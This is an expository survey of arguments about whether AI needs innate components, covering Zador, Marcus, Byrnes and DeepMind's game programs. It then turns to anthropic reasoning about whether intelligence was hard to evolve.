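In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) applies the evidence from animals to AI and argues that animals do not owe their abilities mainly to clever learning algorithms. A colt walks within hours of birth and a spider hatches ready to hunt, which leaves almost no time for learning of any kind. By contrast, one artificial network that answered questions about pictures had trained on more than ten million labeled examples. A child who received one label every second, day and night, would need almost four months to get as many. Some researchers inferred that children must have a much better way of learning from unlabeled experience, but that would not explain what colts and spiders can do so early.

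Some species of deer mice dig long, complex burrows, and closely related species dig simple ones. When mothers of one species raised pups of another, the pups still grew up to dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. Zador explains that selection favors such instincts because they let animals perform well from birth. If one species starts at 98 percent of its adult level and another starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up, more of the first will survive to reproduce. Learning is worth the delay when the environment changes faster than instincts can evolve. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit grows.

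The genome limits how much of its brain's wiring an animal can inherit. The human brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 10^14 in total. Specifying the target of one connection takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a full wiring diagram would take at least 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits, which is about 600,000 times too few. A human can therefore inherit only rules for growing the wiring, although a worm with 302 neurons can inherit each connection individually. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck".

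The genomic bottleneck is compatible with instincts, because a short rule can organize many neurons, but it makes a mind built from a very large number of separately specified modules less likely. Zador notes that the wiring of the visual cortex closely resembles that of the auditory cortex, and suggests that evolution reused one basic circuit with small variations. That would support the hope of finding a general design and training it.

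Zador also disputes the analogy with aircraft. A plane flies faster and farther than a bird but can't dive into water to catch a fish. On this view, what people call general intelligence is a list of equally specific human skills, and only a machine with a brain-like structure could match them all. In 2019 Zador noted that neural networks fell short of a four-year-old in language, reasoning and common sense. Language models, whose architecture owes little to the cortex, have since far surpassed a four-year-old in language and many kinds of reasoning, so the best support for Zador's claim now comes from physical skills.

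### Start-up software and the recombination of ideas

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Brenden Lake and colleagues call an infant's grasp of physics and of other minds "start-up software". Their example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. A DeepMind network practiced for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth of what a professional tester scored after two. A person starts the game already knowing that a floe can support someone standing on it and that bears should be avoided. Lake and colleagues argue that a capable learner needs such knowledge when it meets a new task, but they deliberately take no position on whether the knowledge is innate or learned early.

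An older argument concerns structure instead of knowledge. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. A system that builds thoughts out of symbols has this property automatically, because either name can fill either position. A neural network can learn one sentence without the other, so the mind being a network cannot explain why human understanding is systematic. They argued that if a network became systematic by manipulating symbols, the symbol system would explain the systematicity and the network would only be its hardware.

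Lake and Marco Baroni replied with an experiment in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They gave people 14 examples of a made-up language in which some words stood for colored circles and others for operations such as repeating a circle three times. People then interpreted new combinations correctly about 81 percent of the time. Lake and Baroni also trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a long series of such puzzles, each with a different grammar. The network had to learn the test language from examples in its input. It got about 82 percent right and made errors similar to people's, partly because the researchers had included such errors in its training data.

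This network had no built-in mechanism for handling symbols. But the same type of network fails similar tests after ordinary training, so Fodor and Pylyshyn were still right that the architecture does not guarantee systematicity. This network did better because people had designed its training to reward recombination. On another standard test, it still failed completely when the correct answer was longer than any in its training.

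### What "no free lunch" proves

People who favor built-in components often cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. Suppose three yes-or-no facts determine a yes-or-no answer. There are eight possible combinations of facts and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner sees the answers for six combinations and has to predict the other two. Four rules fit what it has seen, one for each way of filling in the missing answers. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both answers right under one of these rules, one right under two, and none right under the last. On average it does no better than a coin toss. Wolpert's theorem generalizes this result. If all possible rules count equally, every learning algorithm does equally well on cases it has not seen.

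A learner therefore needs a prior. Zador concludes that no completely general-purpose learner can exist, which is correct if "general-purpose" includes worlds with no pattern. But the real world has many patterns, unlike most of the rules in Wolpert's average.

A small prior can be enough for a learner to generalize. Suppose a learner must predict a yes-or-no answer from three yes-or-no facts, and assumes that the answer depends on at most one of them. Only eight rules are then possible: always yes, always no, and for each fact, either copy it or reverse it. Three well-chosen cases identify the right rule and so settle the other five cases. Without the assumption, 32 rules would still fit those three cases. This prior can be stated in one sentence, but it fails if the answer depends on two facts together, and every learner fails in some possible world.

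The proof does not set a minimum size for the prior or require a person to write it. Related theorems apply to search processes, so natural selection also depends on a world with helpful regularities. Natural selection produced brains that expect objects and faces, although none of those expectations were built in at the start.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind built a series of game-playing programs, each starting with less knowledge than the one before. All of them combine a neural network with tree search. The network picks out promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the search follows those moves and the possible replies many steps ahead.

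| System | What people supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Rules of Go, tree search, convolution, hand-made descriptions of positions, about 160,000 human games | Beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 and the world-class player Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules, tree search, convolution, the symmetries of the board | Beat the version that had played Lee 100–0 after three days of training; after 40 days, a larger version beat the strongest earlier version of AlphaGo 89–11 |
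| AlphaZero | Rules of each game, tree search, convolution | Won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against the program Stockfish; won 91 percent of shogi games against the program Elmo and 61 percent of Go games against AlphaGo Zero |
| MuZero | Tree search, convolution, the legal moves in the current position, the outcomes of games | Matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly passed it at Go; its median score on 57 Atari games was about 20 times a human tester's |

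DeepMind said AlphaGo Zero had mastered Go "without human knowledge", starting from a blank slate. Marcus (2018) disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. The paper treats cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its programmers supplied the tree search, the rules, the layout of the board, and convolution, which lets a network recognize the same pattern anywhere on the board. When DeepMind moved on to chess, which lacks the symmetries of Go, its researchers chose to remove the part that exploited them.

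Results from DeepMind's paper support Marcus on the importance of search. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. Its network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, had a rating of 3,055, a little below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Search had also guided the network's training, so some of the network's strength when playing alone came from search too.

Marcus also objected that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a new game and relied entirely on programmers to supply them. Less than two years later, MuZero removed most of that dependence. It learns to turn a position into an internal code, predict how each move changes the code, and estimate how promising each code is. Its tree search uses this learned model instead of the rules. MuZero still needs a real game to play and a list of the legal moves in the current position, but it learns their consequences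 itself. It also scored far above humans on Frostbite, though after much more practice than the earlier network had.

The series does not show how many built-in components general intelligence needs. All four systems kept tree search and convolution, and each copy mastered only the game it had trained on. A person who knows Go can adapt at once to a smaller board or try to lose on purpose. Marcus expects other problems to need other built-in components, and he listed ten candidates in a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. They include representations of objects, sets and places, a notion of causality, and operations on variables, which apply one rule to any item. LeCun answered that none of the ten needs to be innate, although his own best-known contribution, convolution, is a built-in component. Marcus acknowledges that nobody has searched systematically for the innate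 knowledge that would help most across many kinds of problem.

### Necessary but learnable

The case for built-in components also has a gap, because showing that a mind needs a component does not show that a designer has to supply it. The programs' tree search illustrates this. Marcus doubts that people have it innately, and thinks they probably learn to look ahead in games by combining more basic abilities. If so, engineers built in something that evolution did not. The same could be true of other items on the list.

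*Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki overview of the dispute, observes that if intelligence has some crucial ingredient, evolution found it by blind search, and machine learning might find it too. Marcus calls a similar reply weak. In Marcus's view, evolution is a way of building machinery that contains prior knowledge, and calling it "learning" makes the word cover everything. That is a fair point about animals, because a colt doesn't learn to walk in the way that a child learns to read. But engineers also have an outer algorithm, and whether or not its search is called learning, what it finds is already in place when the inner algorithm meets a new task. Zador comes close to this view in suggesting that the usual training of networks on labeled data could equally be called "supervised evolution", since it has to do the work of both evolution and learning within a lifetime.

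Even an animal's inborn abilities may involve a kind of practice. Spelke describes recordings from mice that had not yet begun to see. Their retinas produced waves of activity resembling the patterns that sweep across the eye of a walking animal. This activity could help form or sharpen depth perception before the animal first sees. Genes would then supply the training data and leave some of the wiring to learning. They may also supply innate loss functions, such as pain.

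Defenders of built-in components can still argue that learning everything from scratch is inefficient. Marcus warns that a system that does so may have to repeat much of billions of years of evolution. They can also argue that training will miss a component if the loss never rewards it. This may apply to Merge, an operation that Noam Chomsky proposes as an innate basis of grammar. Evidence from infants cannot settle either argument, because it concerns what evolution provided rather than what other search methods can find.

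Instincts spare animals some of the dangers of learning, as Kokotajlo noted, but a simulated animal can fall a million times without harm. Marcus mentions a robot that could learn to walk but would be more useful if it could already walk when it left the factory. The factory could give it that ability by copying the weights of another robot that had learned to walk.

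## The case that gradient descent corresponds to lifetime learning, not to evolution

When a robot's trained weights are copied into new robots, its training is like evolution for the copies but more like a childhood for the original. Steve Byrnes thinks childhood is the better comparison for AI in general. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) argues that people will write the learning algorithm themselves, and that running it will correspond to what a brain does between birth and adulthood. The engineers' work would then correspond to evolution, so evolution's success would not be an example of what training can do.

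### Three ingredients and another mapping

Byrnes defines the evolution analogy by three ingredients, and expects general AI to lack at least one of them:

- An outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, searches for an inner algorithm.
- The outer algorithm is the lead designer. It settles how the inner algorithm works, and programmers who examine the result cannot tell how it learns anything.
- The inner algorithm is the finished intelligence. It can answer a hard question with no further help from the outer algorithm.

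The human brain fits this description, with evolution as the outer algorithm. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on systems that combine slow and fast learning, notes that evolution "plays no role at 'runtime'", meaning that a person solves problems without further natural selection.

AI could depart from this pattern in two ways. Engineers might design the learner and use automated search only to set a few numbers, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. Byrnes expects some of this but does not count it as evolution, because people would still understand how the learner works. Or the finished system might need its outer algorithm to keep running. Byrnes thinks people are like this if one treats the brain's inborn learning procedure as the outer algorithm and a person's knowledge and habits as the inner one. For example, when someone thinks about a problem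 for ten minutes, they spend the last five relying on what their brain stored during the first five.

This leads to a different mapping, in which the genome corresponds to source code:

| Biology | Evolution analogy | Byrnes's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers who write and revise the code |
| Genome | Trained weights | Source code for the network and its training |
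| Learning within a lifetime | Learning from new input, with fixed weights | Gradient descent |
| An adult's knowledge and skills | What the network can do after reading that input | The trained network |

Byrnes's mapping resembles Turing's, but Byrnes stresses the contrast with evolution more and calls the engineers' work intelligent design. One reader of the essay argued that evolution also plays a part, since code libraries compete, spread and die out within an industry. They do, but programmers can also trace a failure to its cause, which Turing expected to give designers an advantage over evolution.

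The choice of mapping changes what evolution is evidence for. In Byrnes's version, evolution shows that a learner small enough to grow from a genome can become generally intelligent, given a body and some years of experience. That is encouraging for engineers who hope to write such a learner. It shows little about whether gradient descent would find one among the possible settings of a network's weights, because lifetime learning, the counterpart of gradient descent in this mapping, starts only after the learner is in place. Anyone who expects training to produce the learner as well would need evidence from trained networks.

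### Why people might design the learner

Byrnes argues partly from history. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics, then built and tested prototypes, rather than evolving body plans over many generations. People also invented and programmed the well-known learning algorithms. One commenter replied that machine learning differs from other engineering because it already depends on enormous automated searches, and has improved greatly while the outer algorithms changed little. Byrnes conceded that historical comparisons have limits.

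Byrnes sees no conflict between his view and Sutton's bitter lesson. He reads the lesson as a warning against writing facts about the world into a program, such as the value of a queen in chess, not against writing learning algorithms. He points out that all of Sutton's successful examples use algorithms that people wrote.

More generally, Byrnes suggests that automated search works best for designing programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier meets both conditions, since it can label thousands of pictures a second and has to capture many details about the shape and coloring of trucks. A learning algorithm meets neither, since it may run for weeks on a supercomputer and rests on a few simple principles, such as that things a learner has seen before are likely to turn up again.

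The running time limits how much information a search can gain. Suppose an outer algorithm tests each candidate learner by training it from scratch to adult-level understanding. Byrnes guesses that this would take an early system weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. At one month per test, ten years allows 120 tests in a row. If each test only shows whether the latest change helped, the search gains at most 120 bits, enough to adjust some settings but hardly enough to write a new learning algorithm. Running tests in parallel would yield more information, but each would require training a complete system. Byrnes expects programmers to inspect the failed systems and repair them instead of waiting for the search.

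*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the same difficulty with the example of a company whose only feedback is whether it has gone bankrupt. The company has to spread that one bit of feedback over millions of decisions. Selection among many companies can still favor good decisions, but only slowly and at great expense.

Byrnes also expects a learner found by search to run slowly. Computers have fast built-in operations for storing data and comparing numbers. If a network needs to sort a list and its designers did not foresee this, it has to imitate sorting with the operations its architecture provides, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Byrnes thinks this could make the learner slower by orders of magnitude. A commenter estimated a slowdown of well under a factor of ten for most useful algorithms, because engineers can choose an architecture that suits the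 hardware. Neither estimate comes from a measurement. Even a large slowdown would not make such a learner impossible, so this argument is weaker than the one about feedback.

Byrnes names the weakest link in his own case. It is a system that begins with a great deal of knowledge and can also extend that knowledge by itself. No animal starts life that way, in his view, but a language model partly does. He had two doubts about getting there by training:

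- Knowledge competes with learning. A network can pass a quiz on a biology textbook by learning from the book during the test, or by having known its contents all along. Anything it already knows makes the task easier and so reduces the pressure to learn well. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome has little room for knowledge.
- The project would have to solve the central problem twice. Gradient descent would build up knowledge in the weights, and then the trained network would need a second method of building up knowledge without changing them.

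If training did produce such a system, Byrnes wrote, the evolution analogy would plausibly hold after all.

### Loss functions as evolution's main product

In 2021 Byrnes expected programmers to copy the general idea of the brain's learning algorithm, ignore most of the rest, and write their own reward. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, suspects that much of evolution's work went into the part they would ignore. In a 2025 essay for the magazine Asterisk, he divides a learning system into its architecture, its learning rule and its training signals. AI researchers have made great progress with architectures and learning rules, but usually train with a few mathematically simple losses. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that evolution may have built many loss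 functions for different areas of the brain and switched them on at different stages of development. Together they would act as a curriculum. Beavers may find picking up sticks rewarding, while young squirrels pay attention to acorns, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

Marblestone draws on Byrnes's theory that the brain has two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, begins with little useful content and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by the genes and supplies reflexes, rewards and other training signals. The theory has to explain how fixed circuits can trigger fear or shame about things the genes could not have anticipated, such as a mistake made as a guest on a podcast.

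Marblestone's example of a spider shows how the theory deals with this:

1. The steering subsystem has crude senses of its own. When something small and dark moves quickly toward the body, it triggers a flinch, which also counts as a penalty.
2. Neurons in the learning subsystem, perhaps in the amygdala, learn to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. They can use any signal in the person's model of the world.
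3. Signals that represent spiders often come before a flinch, so the predictor strengthens its connections to them.
4. Later, somebody says that there is a spider on the person's back. Nothing has moved, but the words activate the concept of a spider. The predictor responds, and the person feels afraid.

The genes supplied a rule about small dark shapes, and learning extended that rule to cover a sentence. Byrnes calls the predictors that learn such extensions "Thought Assessors" and thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of them.

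Some evidence supports parts of this account. In songbirds, dopamine neurons, which help signal reward, respond to whether a note comes closer to the song the bird has memorized from a tutor. These error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning center. A 2023 study of mice found a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types in the regions that make up the steering subsystem. This finding is harder to interpret because the same regions regulate the heartbeat and other bodily functions that need specialized cells. Marblestone calls the general idea a hunch and says no one has fully worked out the anatomy or the algorithms.

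If the hunch is right, ordinary training would have no counterpart to the most important thing evolution did, because gradient descent minimizes whatever loss people give it and cannot replace that loss with a better one. This strengthens one part of Byrnes's case. It complicates another part, because the learner that evolution built would be less useful by itself. An engineer who copied it without its curriculum might get a system that learns slowly or learns the wrong things. Language models have gained very broad abilities from a simple loss, so breadth does not require an elaborate set of losses, but such a set could help explain how people learn from so much less data.

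### Ghosts instead of animals

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, takes a position between the two mappings. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), he is reluctant to compare AI with animals, because engineers are not running the process that made animals. Evolution gave newborn zebras the ability to run, whereas language models begin by imitating documents people have put on the internet. He compares these models to ghosts, because they are entirely digital imitators of people and a different kind of intelligence from any animal.

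Karpathy nevertheless calls pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to reach a starting point with much already built in, from which reinforcement learning can continue. Patel objected that evolution gives people a way of finding knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining both stores facts and forms general procedures, including those behind in-context learning. He suspects that the stored facts hold models back, because models rely on them when they should be working something out. He would like researchers to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls a cognitive core.

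Karpathy claims in reply that gradient descent has already done some of what Byrnes assigned to engineers. But if pretraining is a different search that produces a different kind of mind, evolution's success is only a loose guide to how far pretraining will go, and the evidence has to come from the procedures Karpathy describes.

### Learning algorithms that searches have found

Byrnes wrote in 2021 that no learning algorithm his readers had heard of came from an automated search over a space of algorithms. A year earlier, *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) had described an evolutionary search that found learning algorithms, starting from empty programs. Each program had a "Setup" part that prepared the memory, a "Predict" part that produced an answer, and a "Learn" part that changed the memory after receiving the correct answer. The search repeatedly picked a few programs at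 random, copied the best of them with a small change, and discarded the oldest program in the population.

Even for a task as simple as fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in ten million did better than a standard method. In a harder test, a small neural network with random weights generated the correct answers. When the search used only one such network, evolution produced a program that stored that network's weights as constants. When it used many networks, say 100, no fixed set of weights worked for all of them, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights by gradient descent. That program included backpropagation, the standard method for calculating the slopes that gradient descent needs in a network with several layers.

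The two outcomes illustrate Byrnes's point that knowledge competes with learning, and they suggest that varying the tasks is a remedy. When the tasks varied enough, stored answers were useless, so the search had to find a learner. But people had made this search much easier by fixing the length of each part of the program and allowing only the operations that a two-layer network needs.

In a less restricted experiment, the search could use 65 operations, most no harder than high-school mathematics. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object in tiny pictures. The best evolved program reached 84.1 percent accuracy, compared with 82.2 percent for a two-layer network that people had designed and tuned with the same amount of computation. The search had produced several techniques that researchers already used, such as adding noise to the input and combining the weights from different stages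 of training.

People still supplied the division into three parts, the list of operations, the tasks and the rule that programs see one example at a time. The search space could not express convolution. The method also depended on very quick tests. Each processor core evaluated between 2,000 and 10,000 programs a second, and the experiment ran 10,000 processes for about five days, for a total of roughly 10^13 programs. The result contradicts the idea that searches cannot find learning algorithms, but it does not answer Byrnes's argument about feedback, which concerns learners that take months to test. It also fits Byrnes's belief that learning algorithms are simple, since the researchers could explain the winning program once they had tidied its code.

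A commenter on Byrnes's essay brought up *AutoML-Zero* and Co-Reyes and Miao's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021). The second paper describes a search that rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard way of improving forecasts of future reward. Byrnes replied that this search had found only a loss formula, containing at most 104 bits of information. To use the formula, he would first have to write what he guessed were thousands of lines of ordinary code. The researchers had also made sure their search space included existing algorithms, so it was unsurprising that the search found one.

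This reply works less well against a line of research at DeepMind. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for both what a system should predict and how it should learn from the prediction. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate how much reward will follow from a situation. The search produced a rule that predicts a different quantity instead. Although the search used only toy problems, the rule also worked to some extent on Atari games.

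In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues took the idea much further. Their learning rule is itself a neural network that starts with random weights. It takes in a system's predictions and the rewards that follow, and determines how the system should change. Many systems learn by this rule at once, each in its own environment. The researchers estimate how a small change to the rule would have affected the systems' performance, adjust the rule accordingly, and repeat. A version trained on 57 Atari games matched or beat leading human-designed algorithms on several sets of games not used in its training. Training in more varied environments improved the rule.

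Byrnes had thought it significant that he knew of no search for learning algorithms that had produced state-of-the-art results. Now there was one, and it produced a network instead of a short, readable formula. The search also got more information from each trial than a pass or fail, because it used a gradient that ran through the learning process. That weakens the calculation based on 120 months and 120 bits, although the learners only had to learn video games, not everything a person learns while growing up.

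Here too, people chose the environments and rewards, and specified what information the rule receives and what it may change. In a commentary in *Nature*, Lehman (2025) credits much of the success to this choice of search space, which was wide enough to contain new algorithms and smooth enough for small steps to reach them. It also ruled out radically different ideas about reinforcement learning, and widening the space would take new human insight. Lehman thinks that a long series of small improvements is unlikely to lead to endless innovation, and that language models that write code might search more like a community of researchers.

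In-context learning challenges Byrnes more directly, because nobody set up a search for learning rules. People chose the transformer architecture, the text and the loss, and the model developed a way of learning from examples during pretraining. Byrnes acknowledged in a note added to his essay that a trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learns in a sense, but he did not count it because he doubted that this kind of learning could be enough for general intelligence. A commenter suspected that his definition of a learning algorithm was close to "an algorithm that humans understand", which would make it true by definition that people design learning algorithms.

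The discussion led to the clearer question of whether a reasonably efficient general AI can do without changing its own weights after training. Byrnes thought it could not. A person who takes up bicycle repair gradually acquires thousands of connected ideas, each of which comes to mind when it applies. He expected that in a language model, only the weights would store knowledge in such an organized way. Others thought a large memory outside the weights could work instead, perhaps with occasional retraining.

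Byrnes also suspected that a model's temporary values, the numbers it computes while reading, could hold much less than its weights. Figures Patel gave for a 70-billion-weight version of the model Llama 3 suggest otherwise. It stores about 320 kilobytes for each token, or piece of a word, that it reads. At two bytes per weight, the stored values for about 440,000 tokens would take up as much space as all the weights. Space is therefore not the main obstacle. Whether a model can organize what it stores there and keep building on it depends on its behavior, which can't be determined in advance from the mapping.

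### Evolution and learning in one model

Some researchers avoid choosing between the two mappings by simulating both processes. In *Gradient Descent Emerges via Natural Selection*, Shen (2025) evolved functions to replace the gradients used to train a network. The functions came to approximate the real gradients closely enough for the network to learn. As in *AutoML-Zero*, an evolutionary search arrived at something like gradient descent, but here people had already supplied the network and the training step that would use the function.

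Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulate evolution in a population of neural networks and use gradient descent for the learning within each lifetime. Each network inherits its starting weights, trains by gradient descent, and is then scored on its performance. The offspring of the best networks inherit their parent's starting weights with small random changes, not the weights it had after training. Animals likewise pass on their genes but not what they have learned. Selection therefore favors networks that learn well, whether or not they start out with any skill.

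One task was to learn facts about plants and animals, for example that a canary can fly. Without evolution, networks needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach a set standard, and after 4,000 generations they needed 148. Before training, the evolved networks were no better at the task than the unevolved ones, so they had inherited an ability to learn the facts faster rather than the facts themselves.

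The journal's editors call the evidence incomplete, and the aptitude may be narrow, since the networks evolved on the same task that they later learned. Part of the gain could also come simply from larger weights. The networks began with weights between −0.1 and 0.1, and very small weights can make early learning slow. Over 4,000 generations, random changes of the size used here would typically move a weight by about 0.6, even without selection. A comparison with networks that had gone through the same mutations without selection would show how much of the improvement came from selection.

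The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much computation it takes to search for a learner. With 100 networks in each generation and 100 passes through the data for each network, the 4,000 generations used 40 million passes. The result saved each later network about 1,450 passes, so nearly 28,000 networks would have to inherit it before the savings matched the passes used in the search. One search can benefit every member of a species or every copy of a network that a company has trained.

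## Whether human intelligence was likely to evolve or a matter of luck

Every version of the argument from evolution assumes that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. If evolution succeeded on Earth only through extraordinary luck, engineers cannot expect a similar search to succeed for them. The assumption is difficult to test because researchers cannot rerun the history of life, as they can a simulation, and count how often it leads to intelligence, and everyone who studies that history lives on a planet where it did.

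Shulman explains the problem by comparing intelligence with sonar. The sonar of bats and dolphins is evidence that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, people would probably not find any on their own planet. The same reasoning fails for intelligence because people would find it on their own planet however hard it was to evolve, which is called an observation selection effect.

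The odds of 1 in 10^1000 in Shulman and Bostrom's hard scenario would require an evolutionary step with no useful partial successes. Suppose a step needs N yes-or-no features to be right at the same time, and having only some of them brings no benefit. Each random attempt then has a 1 in 2^N chance of success, which is 1 in 10^1000 when N is about 3,300. Even 10^40 attempts, a high estimate of how many creatures have ever lived, would improve the odds only to 1 in 10^960. Natural selection normally avoids such a search by building on partial successes.

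### Reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom examine two leading principles:

- The Self-Sampling Assumption: observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. The reference class is the group a person counts as belonging to, such as all humans or all intelligent beings.
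- The Self-Indication Assumption: given that you exist, you should favor hypotheses on which many observers exist, other things being equal.

For example, suppose a universe has 1,000 planets with life. In the easy world, all of them produce intelligent observers, and in the hard world, only one does. Each planet that produces observers has the same number of them, and someone starts out thinking the two worlds are equally likely.

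| | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with intelligent observers | 1,000 | 1 |
| Share of observers whose own planet produced intelligence | 100% | 100% |
| Probability under self-sampling | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under self-indication | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Under self-sampling, the shares are equal, so the probabilities stay the same. Self-indication multiplies each starting probability by the number of observers, which gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the easy world. In Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios, the multiplier is 10^1000. Even if biologists found evidence that made the hard scenario a trillion trillion times more probable than the easy one, a follower of self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

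Shulman supports self-indication with the example of a radio show that tosses a coin, then calls one random number from the phone directory if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. Anyone who gets a call should think tails much more likely. If existing is like getting a call, people should also favor the world with more observers. But the comparison is questionable because people who get no call still exist and can notice that they weren't called, whereas in the hard world there is nobody on the other 999 planets to notice anything.

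Self-sampling also has strange results. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 people if it lands tails. A person then learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1 percent would be after tails, so self-sampling gives heads a probability of 100/101. Self-indication gives heads a probability of one half, because it also favors tails for creating 100 times as many people, which exactly cancels the evidence from the room number. If birth order replaces room numbers, the self-sampling reasoning becomes the "doomsday argument", which treats our early place in human history as evidence that relatively few people will follow us. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, argues that every rival to self-indication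 must accept the doomsday argument.

The best-known objection to self-indication is Bostrom's case of the "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a universe a trillion times larger than the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother with an experiment to decide between them, because the larger universe has more observers and so is almost certainly the real one. Most people find it hard to believe that anyone could settle a question in physics this way. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2002) accepts the philosopher's conclusion, as long as the theories start out about equally likely. *Against Self-Location* (Adlam, 2024) rejects the search for a correct principle and argues that rationality never dictates probabilities purely about which observer one is.

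The self-indication assumption does not favor the easiest possible evolution of intelligence, because humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, fewer planets would have histories like ours, and an older civilization might have settled Earth first. But the assumption would rule out the possibility that intelligence is very hard to evolve almost regardless of what biologists discovered, so evolutionary evidence adds very little to the confidence of anyone who relies on it. Biological evidence matters much more under the self-sampling assumption. Suppose echolocation exists on either 1 percent or 100 percent of planets with observers, and both seem equally likely. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first, because people could have existed without it.

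### Why hard steps would look evenly spaced

Timing is one kind of evidence that survives the selection effect. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that the time intelligence took to appear on Earth was within a factor of about two of the Sun's whole lifetime. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, observers should find themselves on younger planets. Carter also thought it unlikely that the typical time just happened to match the lifetime of a star, since nothing obvious connects the two. That left the possibility that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet has. Most planets would then never produce it, and the few that did would usually do so late.

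Carter attributed the long typical time to a small number of hard steps. Robin Hanson, who later extended the model, compares them to five locks that someone has an hour to open, in order, by trial and error. The easiest takes 0.01 hours on average and the hardest takes 100 hours, and we hear only about the rare people who succeed. In one such success, the three hardest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. Nobody could tell from these times that the locks' expected times differ by a factor of 100. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take only about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in successful attempts.

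A hard step is about equally likely to occur at any moment in the available time. Given that n hard steps all occur in order within time T, they fall like n random points on a line. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, including the one between the last step and the end, and each gap has the same average length, T/(n + 1). This average doesn't depend on how difficult each hard step is.

Suppose Earth became habitable 4.5 billion years ago and will remain so for another billion. With five steps in those 5.5 billion years, the average gap would be 5.5/6, or about 0.92 billion years. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) identifies the five most popular candidates for these steps in the literature. For comparison, the table gives their dates in billions of years before the present.

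| Candidate step | Average date in the model | Evidence on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 3.6 | At least 3.5, perhaps 4.1 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 2.7 | Before 2.4 to 2.2 |
| Complex (eukaryotic) cells | 1.8 | About 1.9 to 1.6 |
| Animals | 0.8 | At least 0.58 |
| Humans | About today | 0.0002 |

Mills and colleagues calculate that the actual gaps average 0.84 billion years, with the shortest at 0.5 to 0.6 and the longest at 1.1 to 1.4. The average fits the model well, but it depends only on when life began, when humans appeared and how many steps one counts, not on when the intermediate steps occurred. The model also does not predict even spacing on any particular planet, because random points often fall close together. With five hard steps, all four gaps between them would be at least 0.5 billion years on only about one successful planet in ten. Earth's steps are more evenly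 spaced than the model would usually predict.

The time remaining is more informative. If all the steps occur before the end of a 5.5-billion-year period, the chance that they are all complete with 1.1 billion years to spare is 0.8^n. For seven hard steps this is 21 percent, for 20 it is about 1 percent, and for 100 it is about 2 in 10 billion. Under this model, the time remaining is therefore strong evidence against hundreds of hard steps, but it doesn't limit how difficult any one step could be, and even a single step with odds of 1 in 10^1000 would be consistent with it.

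Several hard steps are also unlikely to have occurred close together. In the five-step case, the chance that a given pair of neighboring steps occurred within six million years of each other is about half a percent. Shulman and Bostrom infer that probably at most one hard step has occurred since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. The timing matters for AI because engineers already have computers, so luck in the evolution of brains could affect them directly, while luck in the origin of life or cells matters little.

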